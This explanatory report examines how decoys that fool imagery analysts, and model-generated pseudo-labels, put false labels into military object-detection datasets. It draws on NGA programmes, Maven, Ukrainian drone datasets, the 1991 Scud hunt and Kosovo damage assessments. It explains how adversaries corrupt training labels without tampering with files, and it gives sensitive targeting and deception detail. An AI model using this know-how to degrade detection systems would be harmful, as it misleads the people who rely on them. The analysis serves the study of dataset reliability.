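# Label errors from deceived imagery analysts and model-assisted annotation in military datasets

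## Who decides what is true in a military image dataset?

Armed forces use image-recognition models to find and identify objects such as tanks or missile launchers in pictures from satellites, aircraft and drones. These models learn from images in which someone has already marked the objects and recorded what they are in labels. Many of these labels come, directly or indirectly, from imagery analysts, who specialize in identifying equipment and activity in such pictures. An opponent can deceive an analyst with a decoy, an object meant to be mistaken for real military equipment. If the analyst records the decoy as a launcher and that record later becomes a label, the model learns that launchers look like the decoy.

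Wrong labels in civilian machine learning datasets mostly come from haste, boredom or unclear instructions. Military datasets have the same problems, plus an adversary who is trying to cause mistakes. The damage one mistake can do depends on whose judgement counts as true in the dataset and on how many later steps rely on that judgement without checking it.

### How a detection model learns

The usual task is object detection, in which the model draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object of interest and names the object. A training label likewise consists of four numbers that locate the box in the image and a class from a set list ("missile launcher", "truck", "tank"). Defense One's *NGA deepens push into AI with country’s largest data-labeling effort* (2024) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces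 imagery intelligence for the US military and government. He described labelling as the step where "the human actually identifies the object" and then passes that identification on in a form the model can use.

During training, the model predicts boxes for an image and, for each box, a probability for every class on the list. A formula called the loss function compares the prediction with the label and returns a penalty. For the class, the standard penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the class on the label. Another term grows as the predicted box gets further from the labelled one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. This process repeats through the whole training set, usually many times.

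If an analyst has labelled a plywood decoy "missile launcher", the same formula gives a penalty of about 0.1 to a model that assigns "missile launcher" a probability of 0.9. If the class list also contains "decoy", a model that correctly assigns 0.9 to "decoy" and only 0.05 to "missile launcher" gets a penalty of about 3.0. Training will push the second model towards the analyst's mistake, because the label is the only information about the object in the formula.

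Testing misses the same errors. Developers hold back some of the labelled images and count how often the model's answers match the labels. A detection typically counts as correct if its class matches the label and its box overlaps the labelled box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and one half is a common threshold. On a held-back image of the plywood launcher, "missile launcher" counts as correct and "decoy" as an error. A model can therefore get excellent test results and still mistake decoys for real launchers.

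When a decoy is labeled as the real thing, normally only the name is wrong. The box around it is still accurate because there is an object of about that size in that spot.

### Ground truth, mostly from above

Developers call the labels they train and test against "ground truth". The term comes from remote sensing, where a researcher could check a satellite map of wheat fields by sending someone to look at them. Nobody can do that for a launcher forty kilometres behind enemy lines. Some military labels rest on better knowledge, because an army knows what it parked on its own test range and troops can walk around a captured vehicle. But for equipment in territory an opponent controls, ground truth is ordinarily the opinion of a trained person looking at pixels, sometimes with other intelligence. Mark Munsell, NGA's director of data and digital innovation, told a 2024 conference that "literally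 for us, seeing is believing", according to Breaking Defense's *‘AI gold mine’*.

When a decoy misleads the analyst labeling an image, the resulting training example pairs an authentic image with a wrong label. The sensor recorded exactly what stood in the field, and nobody altered a file, broke into a server or inserted a synthetic picture. Data poisoning usually means that an attacker tampers with the training data itself. Here the deception happened before the camera took the picture, so a check on the file's integrity will not detect it.

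### One object's way into the training set

NGA offers the best public view of how an analyst's opinion becomes a label. The steps below come from official documents, officials' statements and trade reporting. The example, a dummy launcher that an opponent has parked at the edge of a wood, is hypothetical.

After a satellite photographs the wood, an analyst has to say what is there. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Geospatial Intelligence in Joint Operations* (2017), the US military's doctrine for this work, sorts it by urgency. First-phase reporting answers immediate questions and is due within 24 hours. For live drone video, it can be as little as a call-out over chat. Second-phase reporting takes one to seven days and can draw on several kinds of intelligence and several missions. Third-phase work has no deadline and produces detailed, authoritative studies.

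A false identification can enter as early as the original report. A dummy is presumably most likely to fool the analyst in the first phase, when the analyst may have only one picture and little time. A later phase might catch the error, say because a radar image looks wrong or the "launcher" has not moved in a month, but the correction may not reach everything that people have built on the first report in the meantime.

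The report then becomes a structured record. Structured Observation Management is NGA's framework for recording what analysts see in a standard form, so that software can search, count and compare observations that would otherwise sit in prose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tie it to a wider practice of filing information from all sources under known objects, such as a unit or a place. Sue Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said in Trajectory Magazine's *NGA Seeks to Achieve Object Contextualization* (2017) that most of the recording was still manual, and asked industry to help automate it. NGA's (2025) guide to its capabilities lists Structured Observation Management next to computer vision and automated reporting as parts of ASPEN, the system its analysts are to use for production work. By this point the database lists the dummy as a launcher at a known place and time, and other analysts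 can find that entry and build on it.

The step from record to label matters most here, and NGA has said openly that it wants more of it. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an NGA page on the agency's plans, lists "improving Structured Observation Management conversion to labels" and "increasing analyst feedback to models" among its objectives. "Improving" suggests that some conversion already happens. The page gives no technical detail, but the task largely determines the steps. A person or a script has to find the image behind the record, turn map coordinates into a box in pixels, and translate the analyst's term into a class on the model's list. (The 2025 guide also describes work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to align their vocabularies, which would make the translation easier.) None of these steps requires checking again whether the object recorded as a launcher is one.

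Converting an analyst's judgment into a label can also remove the analyst's uncertainty. A careful analyst may have written "probable launcher", but an ordinary detection label records only a class and a box. Unless the developers store the uncertainty separately and use it in training, the model is trained on a definite claim that the analyst never made.

The agency wants to turn its analysts' reports into labels because the analysts already identify objects as part of their jobs, so the models get expert training data at little extra cost. Most of these labels are probably better than what a hired labeller would produce from the picture alone. But any error in a report carries over into the label, and the wrong label looks just like the correct ones around it.

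NGA is also training models on analysts' reports. Munsell announced in 2024 that the agency had begun to combine its satellite images with "millions and millions of finely curated humans' reports" about them. The model learns which descriptions go with which images, so the analyst's text replaces the class name as the label. Breaking Defense describes the archive as well organised and carefully vetted over decades. That vetting should have removed many slips, but it may not have removed decoys recorded as real equipment, because a reviewer looking at the same image could be fooled in the same way. Munsell hopes that analysts will be able to ask the system whether a certain kind of object has ever appeared in a certain part of the world. If an analyst once reported dummies as launchers, the system will wrongly answer that launchers have appeared there.

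### Labels under contract

Analysts' records cannot supply everything a detector needs. A training set needs many examples, each with a tight box around it, including dull ones that no analyst would bother to report. So NGA also buys labels. In September 2024 it asked for bids on Sequoia, its largest data labelling contract to date, with a ceiling of $708 million over up to seven years (NGA, 2024). If the agency spent all of it over seven years, the average would be about $100 million a year. Defense One cites an estimate of $800 million for worldwide spending on data labelling in 2022.

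In September 2025, NGA awarded the Sequoia contract to Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company founded in 2020 that specialises in labelling sensitive and classified data. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* reports a three-year base period with one four-year option, and lists BAE Systems' US subsidiary, the satellite-imagery firm Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence) and Whiteboard Federal as partners. According to the company's announcement in Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*, the work will serve several NGA programmes and other parts of the military and the intelligence community.

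A contractor can therefore also label a dummy as real. The labeller might copy an analyst's mistake or make the same mistake independently on an image that no analyst reported on. How likely this is depends partly on what the labeller sees besides the image. A labeller with a class list and a quota has less to go on than an analyst who has watched the same wood for a year, though a firm with cleared staff can in principle receive more context.

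In August 2026 the contractor, Enabled Intelligence, also took on Seekr, an AI company, as a subcontractor across its national security work. *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Seekr will build AI agents to speed up both the labelling and the quality checks, while keeping to an accuracy standard of 95 per cent. Firms score a label by comparing it with a reference answer, which commonly comes from a more senior labeller or from agreement among several. If those people also worked from the image, a good dummy labelled as a launcher would count as correct. A firm could use a stronger reference, such as equipment whose identity somebody has confirmed on the ground, but the percentage alone does not show which kind it used.

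### Maven at both ends of the chain

The best-known user of these labels is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI into military work. NGA took over its imagery side in January 2023. Maven's computer-vision models detect, classify and track objects, and NGA wrote in its announcement of Sequoia that these models "rely heavily on robust data labeling".

Maven also produces labels, and NGA credits it with generating millions of them. The agency's wording leaves unclear whether people working for the programme made these labels, its models did, or both. GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* paraphrases Whitworth as saying that AI labels imagery, which then goes to analysts. This suggests that the models made at least some of the labels. The volume of imagery creates pressure to use models for this work. In 2022 the chief technology officer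 of Maxar, the satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. NGA expects the volume of available data to triple over the next decade.

The dummy at the edge of the wood is now in the training set, labeled "missile launcher". Developers train a model on this set and deploy the model to detect objects in new images, a step called inference. One of the new images shows a second dummy from the same workshop. The model may well draw a box around it and label it a launcher with some confidence, since this is what its training rewarded.

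If developers feed that output back into training, the dataset gains a second false launcher without an analyst being fooled again. The error enters through the model's own label, which machine-learning researchers call a pseudo-label, meaning a label assigned by a model and then used to train one.

Alternatively, a person may check the model's detection first. In the Maven Smart System, the software through which commanders and analysts use Maven's output, a detection appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen. CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating AI-generated labels, and that the software makes this quick. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* reports that Whitworth has also said verifying a detection takes people. A trained eye is a strong safeguard against a model's everyday mistakes, such as labeling a shed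 as a truck. It is a weaker safeguard against the dummy, because the reviewer sees much the same evidence that fooled the first analyst, and the model has already marked the dummy as a detection.

Errors can therefore also enter a dataset when an analyst confirms a wrong label, and these are probably the hardest to spot afterwards because the record now contains an expert's agreement. Confirmations are presumably part of the "analyst feedback" that NGA wants to increase, but neither the agency nor CSIS specifies which of a user's clicks reach a training set, or after what further review. Whitworth did describe the teaching as continual, with people regularly instructing and refining "that entry level analyst, known as a model".

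NGA has said publicly that it converts observations into labels, trains on its report archive, buys labels in bulk and wants analysts to correct its models. But the claim that a decoy has gone through the whole cycle is an inference from how these steps fit together. Several checks could stop the error. A later report may correct the first one, a reviewer may reject the label, and NGA has a pilot scheme for testing and accrediting finished models. The error can also enter at other points, for instance when a strike hits the decoy and the damage assessment counts a destroyed launcher.

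### Ukraine and China

Ukraine has the largest advertised collection of labelled combat imagery, most of it from drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform for training models on 5 million annotated battlefield frames. The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026) reports that much of this material comes from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management system, and that new combat footage keeps arriving. The ministry has said that systems trained on the data process more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The 70 per cent figure measures how much the military uses the models, not how accurate they are or how many of the targets were real.

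Access to Ukraine's combat imagery has widened quickly. Britain became the first foreign partner in August 2026, and up to 12 British defence companies may train models on the data, which must stay inside Ukraine's system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). Denmark's new military AI centre followed in November, when the collection still held five million images (Teige, 2026, *Danish Military Joins Ukraine’s AI Lab*). A separate platform, Brave1 Dataroom, supplies visual and thermal images of aerial targets, chiefly for work on interceptor drones. More than 100 Ukrainian companies already use it (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

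Much less is public about how the labels are made. Ruslan Prylypko of Aerorozvidka, a volunteer group that helped develop Ukraine's drones, says in CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* that "everything is carefully tagged and classified" by type of object, so developers can pick out exactly the examples a product needs. His description doesn't cover who annotates the frames or what an annotator does with a vehicle that might be a dummy. Drones often get closer than satellites and may film the same object again after a strike, so a Ukrainian annotator will sometimes have better evidence than the analyst in the NGA example.

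Labels can also move between these pools. DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Enabled Intelligence, the Sequoia contractor, added more than half a million hours of already labelled Ukrainian drone footage to its commercial library. The company's chief executive, Peter Kant, promotes the footage as "real — not simulated, not a controlled environment". That is an advantage for most purposes, but because nobody staged the scenes, there was no organiser to tell the labellers which vehicles were genuine.

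There is very little information on China. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, from November 2025, mentions recent guidance, which it does not name, with rules for how military units collect, label and track data from start to finish. The rules feed into training scenarios, reviews after exercises and performance scores, according to the article. It also reports that in August 2023 a Chinese air force drone regiment began to mix real and fake targets in its drills. The people running a drill know where they put the fakes, so the labels on that footage could at least be based on that knowledge.

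## How often do decoys deceive the people who read imagery?

The organisers of a drill can count how many of their decoys fooled the crews, but nobody has the full count in war. The army that sets out a decoy can see a missile hit it, but doesn't know how many analysts dismissed it. The opposing army doesn't know how many decoys it mistook for real equipment, so it can count only the ones it identified. Wartime figures are therefore counts of successes or discoveries, often from someone who benefits from making them look good, and they can't be used to calculate a rate. Experiments do produce rates, but the best-documented ones test people on ordinary vehicles rather than on objects built to deceive them.

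### What a decoy has to copy

An analyst starts with shape and size. From above, a Scud missile launcher is a vehicle about 13 metres long with a missile lying along its back. The analyst can measure the object using the scale of the image, and its shadow shows the height and side profile that a view from straight above hides. A decoy maker can reproduce all of this easily, because a full-size copy with the right outline has the right length and casts the right shadow.

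Heat is harder to imitate because an engine warms up when a vehicle drives and cools after it parks, so infrared images from different hours should differ. A dummy needs a heater to look like a vehicle that has just driven. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European land force commanders, notes that the heat from decoys is often too inconsistent or too static to fool advanced sensors.

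Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from microwave echoes, which depend on a target's material and internal structure as well as its shape. A wooden tank can therefore look like a tank in a photograph and like something else in a radar image. In June 2026 the Danish armed forces tested decoys, including metal ones designed to return a realistic echo, against the satellites of the radar company ICEYE. According to ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, telling such copies from real equipment takes good images, repeated passes from different angles and skill in reading radar images. ICEYE, which sells radar images, gives no figure for how often anyone told them apart correctly.

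Some cheap decoys now supposedly copy several signatures at once. The Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises inflatable weapons that imitate the heat and radio emissions of real ones, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026). Brüggmann (2026) writes in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* that the inflatables Russia uses can also fool radar. An advertisement is weak evidence that a decoy can do this, and a decoy that fools one radar at one angle may fail against another.

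A decoy's surroundings are probably the hardest thing to fake. Heavy vehicles leave ruts, so a launcher in the middle of a field with no tracks leading to it looks suspicious (though the truck that delivered a dummy also leaves tracks). A working launcher also has a crew and supply vehicles, and it eventually moves. Robitaille mentions inflatable bridges that Serbian forces put up in 1999 in places without roads. Some deceivers now fake the surroundings too. Gauss's catalogue includes inflatable hangars that give off heat, as if they had equipment inside, and Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) describes fake Russian positions with dummy soldiers along roads in occupied territory.

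### What tests of observers have found

How much of this an analyst can use depends first on resolution. Leachtenauer gives standard thresholds in pairs of light and dark lines across the target. An observer needs about 1 pair to detect a military vehicle, 4 to tell a tank from a truck and 6.4 to name the model. Telling a good decoy from the model it copies presumably takes more. An image can therefore be sharp enough for an analyst to label an object "missile launcher" but too coarse to show that it is made of plywood.

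*Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998), written for the US Air Force, reviews several tests of this kind. (A TEL is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a missile.) In one test with real radar images, observers detected a launcher 94 per cent of the time when each pixel covered about 1.2 by 1.8 metres, and 87 per cent of the time when it covered 2.6 by 2.6 metres. In another, with simulated images, detection stopped improving once the resolution reached about 0.9 metres. Viewing angle can matter more than resolution. When observers had to tell warships from merchant ships at a simulated 26 kilometres, they were right about 80 per cent of the time when they saw the ship from the side, and about 10 per cent of the time when it pointed almost straight at them.

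Confusion also depends heavily on how alike two vehicles are. In a 1997 test by O'Kane and colleagues, 18 tank gunners looked at thermal images of Russian and American vehicles and named the exact type if they could, or just "tank" or "truck" if they were unsure. Even so, 45 per cent of the names they gave were wrong. The researchers scored each pair of vehicles by how many visible features separated them, such as wheels or tracks, a gun, or a cargo bed. A quarter of all confusions involved vehicles one feature apart, and fewer than 5 per cent involved vehicles nine features apart.

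See and colleagues' own experiment looks far more reassuring. Ten observers, nine of them airmen, each judged 1,560 simulated radar images, looking for a Scud launcher among up to three army cargo carriers. When they reported a launcher in an image that contained one, they pointed to the right object 99.3 per cent of the time and to a cargo carrier 0.5 per cent of the time. But the carrier is less than half as long as the launcher, and the researchers suspected that its radar return was too different to be confusing. The observers had also studied both vehicles from every angle in the test, and about three quarters of the images contained a launcher, far more than in a real search. The result is good evidence that trained people seldom mistake a short truck for a long launcher, but decoy makers match the launcher's length.

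Analysts also vary in skill. In *Using Cognitive Task Analysis and Eye Tracking to Understand Imagery Analysis*, Kurland, Gertner and colleagues report a gap between senior and junior analysts at NGA, and say that some of the experts' knowledge is hard to teach because it isn't well documented.

The effect of time pressure is harder to quantify. The observers in the launcher experiment worked at their own pace, and with two or three cargo carriers in the picture, they took longer but were no less accurate. An analyst with a deadline may not have the extra seconds, and look-alikes could then cause mistakes instead of delays.

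Expectation affects how an analyst judges an ambiguous object. See and colleagues use signal detection theory, which separates an observer's *sensitivity* (how well they can tell targets from other things) from their *bias* (how ready they are to answer "target"). An analyst who has just heard that launchers operate in a certain valley will more readily identify an object there as a launcher. With the same eyesight and training, they will catch more real launchers and accept more fakes.

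### The Scud hunt of 1991

Poor views, haste and strong expectations were all present when a US-led coalition hunted the mobile launchers from which Iraq fired Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the Gulf War. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen reviewed these claims in the 1993 summary report of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force had commissioned. They conclude, in a passage reproduced on Frontline's *weapons* page, that most and perhaps all of the reported launchers were decoys, vehicles such as tanker trucks, or other things with "Scud-like" signatures. They could not confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. The Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents* later repeated the first finding. The conclusion is more credible than most figures about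 decoys because American officials had nothing to gain from it.

The claims also seem too high for the size of Iraq's fleet. *Scud War, Round Three*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the coalition's commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, had said the allies had identified 20 mobile launchers. Aircrews and special forces together claimed about five times as many. Headquarters may have discounted most of these reports, since the wartime announcement reported by Time magazine was of 16 mobile launchers destroyed. Even that figure was too high, and a Pentagon spokesman later conceded that damage to the Scuds "was less than we previously thought".

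The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM* (1991), a declassified assessment, attributes the many false targets both to decoys and to Iraq's habit of operating launchers in areas with many other vehicles. The published findings don't divide the hundred or so claims between the two causes. The difference matters less for a dataset, because labeling a tanker truck "launcher" is as wrong as labeling a dummy "launcher".

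The people who made these mistakes were mostly aircrews rather than imagery analysts. More than 80 per cent of the launches happened at night, and a launcher could be on its way to a hiding place within minutes. Aircrews saw 42 launches but found the target well enough to attack it in only 8 cases. The Defense Intelligence Agency later reviewed imagery and some gun-camera film, and found that many of the reported kills were of similar-looking vehicles. A slower review therefore caught errors, at least when someone had a reason to do one.

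### Wooden launchers and missing tanks

In 2022 Ukraine put out wooden replicas of HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Russian drones spotted them and sent their locations to cruise-missile ships in the Black Sea. A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that the replicas had drawn at least 10 Kalibr missiles after a few weeks in the field. The paper reviewed photographs of the replicas, but the missile count comes from one unnamed official on the side that built them. Ten missiles may also mean fewer than ten deceptions, because Russia may have fired several at one replica. Nobody has reported how many replicas drew no missiles after drones flew over them.

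Russia's claims are partly consistent with this story. A US diplomat told the paper that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which was 16 at the time. The Pentagon said that all of them were accounted for, although the paper could not verify how many still worked. George Barros, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, thought Russian forces might well be counting decoys as kills. They might also have been exaggerating, and an outsider can't tell from the total whether drone operators were deceived or the ministry inflated the count. This kind of deception is still going on four years later. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions a recent Russian strike that destroyed a fake Ukrainian fighter jet.

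Russian troops place dummy weapons in plain view near real ones that they hide much better. In December 2026 Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described one such dummy, of a mobile launcher called Kozerog, which Ukraine's 42nd Brigade had discovered and filmed. Oleksii Falin, the brigade's spokesperson, explained that after Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators know that something is there and look for the gun, but they may find the dummy first. In another case Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired, and hid the working tank in a better-camouflaged shelter nearby.

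The brigade saw through the deception in these cases, and it offers no estimate of how often the trick works. If the trick does work, it can cause two errors in a training image: the dummy gets a box and the label "launcher", and the hidden weapon gets no box. A detector trained on that image normally learns to treat everything outside the boxes as background, including the weapon.

### When analysts become suspicious

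Édouard Maurin, who fought at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that a decoy is useful even when it fails, because it either creates a false picture or uses up an analyst's attention before the analyst rejects it. Maurin calls both effects hypotheses. Over time, analysts who have found many dummies may also start to doubt real equipment and record a real launcher as a decoy.

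That second kind of error is hard to find in the history of any war. A strike on a dummy leaves wreckage and film that somebody may examine later, but when an analyst dismisses a real launcher as a decoy, nobody attacks it and it drives away. The public record would therefore show more decoys mistaken for real targets even if the opposite mistake were common. Robitaille quotes a US Army manual on trials from the 1980s and 1990s, in which camouflage, concealment and decoys "greatly reduced correct target attacks". That drop could come from attacks on decoys, hesitation over real targets, or camouflage that worked.

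When an analyst mistakes a real launcher for a decoy, the effect on the dataset depends on the class list. If the list includes "decoy", the launcher is mislabelled as one. If it doesn't, the analyst probably leaves the launcher unlabelled, and the model learns to ignore objects that look like it.

### How the number of decoys changes the labels

Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that analysts view 40 real launchers and 60 decoys, and label 90 per cent of the real launchers and 50 per cent of the decoys "launcher". They produce 36 correct launcher labels and 30 false ones, so 30 of the 66 launcher labels, or 45 per cent, are wrong. An analyst who hears that the team recognises nine out of ten launchers could easily miss how many launcher labels are wrong.

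In general, with R real launchers and D decoys in view, the false share of launcher labels is

fD / (hR + fD)

where h is the fraction of real launchers that analysts call launchers and f is the fraction of decoys they call launchers. The table keeps R at 40 and h at 90 per cent.

| Decoys in view | False share if half the decoys fool analysts | If a quarter do | If a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
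| 15 | 17% | 9% | 4% |
| 30 | 29% | 17% | 8% |
| 60 | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 120 | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 240 | 77% | 63% | 40% |

Better analysts help in every row. But if training halves how often decoys fool them, an opponent can cancel the gain by doubling the number of decoys, which may be easier. Militarnyi reports that some inflatable aircraft cost a few hundred dollars, although Robitaille puts more conventional military decoys at €30,000 to €150,000. It is unclear how many decoys Russia has. Brüggmann, citing the trade-data platform Import Genius, reports that Russia imported about €110 million of decoys, mostly from China. Militarnyi, citing The Telegraph, reports at least 10 billion roubles of Chinese imports, probably the same trade, and notes that the customs code also covers sports and camping equipment.

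Hiding real equipment raises the share of false labels, as adding decoys does. If good camouflage hides 30 of the 40 launchers in the example, the analysts label 9 real launchers and 30 decoys, and 77 per cent of their launcher labels are false. The Russian combination of visible dummies and hidden weapons is therefore awkward for anyone who builds a dataset from drone imagery. The tanker trucks of 1991 are the extreme case, in which observers can't tell two kinds of object apart at all. Then h and f are equal, and the false share is the proportion of look-alikes in the area.

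Could the analysts just be stricter? Signal detection theory makes it possible to work out the price. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For 90 and 50 per cent, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. Analysts with the same sensitivity who have grown suspicious might call only 10 per cent of decoys launchers, but then they would recognise only 50 per cent of the real ones, because 0 − (−1.28) is also 1.28. With 40 launchers and 60 decoys, they would produce 20 correct launcher labels and 6 false ones. The false share falls from 45 to 23 per cent. But they would now also call 20 real launchers decoys, up from 4, and 27 per cent of their decoy labels would be wrong, compared with 12 per cent before.

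To escape this trade-off, analysts need more information about each object, such as a radar pass, a second angle or a week of observation to see whether it moves. Having several analysts vote on the same picture adds no new evidence.

The rates will also change over time. Maurin suggests that a convincing imitation may have its best chance when the other side first meets it, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. The same is plausible for people. Analysts who have seen one dummy Kozerog up close will be harder to fool with the next, until the workshop changes the design. Any dummies they labelled as real before learning the difference are already in the files.

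## How does a false battle damage assessment become a training label?

A battle damage assessment (BDA) is the official estimate of what a strike hit and how much damage it did. When a missile hits a wooden decoy launcher, the wreckage could reveal the mistake, but the analysts assessing the strike may see only a scorched patch from several kilometres up, and they have a file that identifies the target as a launcher. If they wrongly conclude that the launcher was real, the records contain two official judgements with the same error, the original identification and the BDA, and a developer can turn either one into a training label.

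### Three phases, two labels

US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases. Assessors first look for physical damage, such as a hole in a roof or a burnt hull. They then estimate functional damage, which is how much of its ability to do its job the target has lost. Finally, they assess the wider target system, such as an air defence network that has lost one of its radars. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out this method in an instruction on combat assessment, and the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) still teaches it.

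Suppose a strike burns the dummy launcher at the edge of the wood. Assessors report that the launcher is destroyed, that it can't fire, and that the enemy brigade has one fewer launcher. All three findings assume that the target was identified correctly before the strike. An assessor can question that identification, but the three phases of the assessment measure damage, so someone in a hurry can complete them without identifying the object again.

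A strike on a dummy launcher can give a dataset two kinds of label. An identity label marks the object in the pre-impact footage as a launcher because it was struck as one. A damage label records the outcome, such as "destroyed", for a pair of before-and-after images. Here the identity label is false, and the damage label is true only of the plywood dummy. A model trained on such pairs may learn to associate a destroyed launcher with a black mark and no chassis. It could then classify a real launcher that is burnt out but still standing on its axles as only damaged.

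The identity label may do more harm, because a confirmed kill looks like good evidence that the target was a launcher. A developer who wants only well-supported examples of launchers might well start with targets that the air force filmed exploding.

### What an explosion proves

Seeing an explosion changes the odds that the target was real only if real targets and decoys explode differently. Bayes' rule makes this exact. For any piece of evidence E,

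odds after = odds before × P(E | real) / P(E | decoy)

where P(E | real) is the chance of seeing E if the target was real, and P(E | decoy) the chance if it was a decoy. A bomb flashes when it goes off, whatever it lands on. The two chances are then about equal, their ratio is 1, and the odds stay where they were.

In the earlier example, analysts called 66 objects launchers, of which 36 were real and 30 were decoys. If bombs hit all 66, assessors see 66 explosions and still count the 30 decoys as launchers, now marked "destroyed".

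A secondary explosion, in which fuel or ammunition inside the target explodes after the bomb does, is better evidence. Suppose, again with invented rates, that 60 per cent of real launchers and 5 per cent of decoys produce one. That gives about 22 real launchers and one or two decoys, so a target with a secondary explosion has about a 94 per cent probability of having been real. An opponent can undermine this test by putting a few cans of fuel in the decoys. If half the decoys burn convincingly, the probability falls to 59 per cent, only slightly above the 55 per cent from before the strike.

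Phil Haun flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo in 1999 and went back in 2010 to check some of the strikes. *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019) describes a metal barn about 60 metres long, with muddy tracks leading to the door and earth banks like those used to shelter tanks. The day before Haun attacked it, other pilots had hit a building where drone footage had shown military vehicles hiding, and had reported secondary explosions and odd yellowish-green smoke. Haun and then two Turkish F-16s bombed the barn, which burned with smoke of the same colour. Haun counted the attack as a success for more than ten years.

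The family who owned the barn explained that Serbian tanks had stood in it but had left the day before. The bombs killed 60 sheep and burned a tractor and a car. Every clue was correct but a day old, and nobody had set out a decoy. The fire matched what Haun expected, and any of the pilots could truthfully have confirmed that the barn burned.

Haun, a pilot, was cautious about reporting kills and counted a strike as one only after seeing both a direct hit and secondary explosions. That happened three times in 73 airstrikes. Haun describes a mission report made without better sensors or an observer on the ground as "at best an informed guess".

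### Kosovo, 1999

Haun's strikes were part of a 78-day NATO air campaign against Yugoslavia, whose forces were driving ethnic Albanians out of Kosovo. On 10 June 1999, as the campaign ended, US Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Henry Shelton presented a chart of enemy losses that included about 120 tanks. The chart didn't specify whether NATO had destroyed, damaged or merely attacked the tanks, according to *Disjointed War*, a RAND study for the US Army. But Cohen spoke of "destroying" more than a third of the armoured vehicles. Six days later the Yugoslav commander, General Nebojša Pavković, said he had lost 13 tanks.

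General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, ordered a review. In July a team of about 35 people visited 429 places where pilots had reported hits. Another group of 200 spent nine weeks comparing 1,955 mission reports with the team's findings, cockpit video, satellite images and other intelligence. In September Clark announced a new figure of 93 tanks hit. The ground team had found 26 of them destroyed beyond repair.

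*Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999) reports that NATO examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns (artillery pieces on their own tracked or wheeled chassis). Besides the 26 wrecks, NATO accepted 67 strikes on other evidence. It judged that 19 were duplicate reports and nine had hit decoys, and it could not confirm the remaining 60.

Then, in May 2000, Newsweek published much lower numbers from a draft report by the ground team, under the headline "The Kosovo Cover-Up". The team had found 14 destroyed tanks, and evidence for just 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had treated as confirmed. Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) sets the rival counts side by side:

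| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Part of the gap comes from counting self-propelled guns as tanks. The ground team found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which together make up NATO's figure of 26. Air Force Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) explains that the guns look like tanks and that pilots would have reported them as tanks. This hardly matters for a count of enemy armour, but if a script had copied "tank" from the mission reports into a training set, 12 of the 26 best-documented labels in the campaign would have been wrong without any deception.

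The rest of the gap mostly concerns missing wrecks. The Air Force argued that the ground team had counted only what remained. The sites were between four weeks and three months old when the team arrived, and armies normally recover damaged vehicles. *True Blue* reports that Yugoslav forces used about a hundred heavy transporters to take tanks home. Its author had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, but Haun, who had flown for the Air Force himself, heard a similar account from villagers. At one site, they said that a gun had burned so completely that there was nothing left to remove, and that either the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away the other damaged vehicles.

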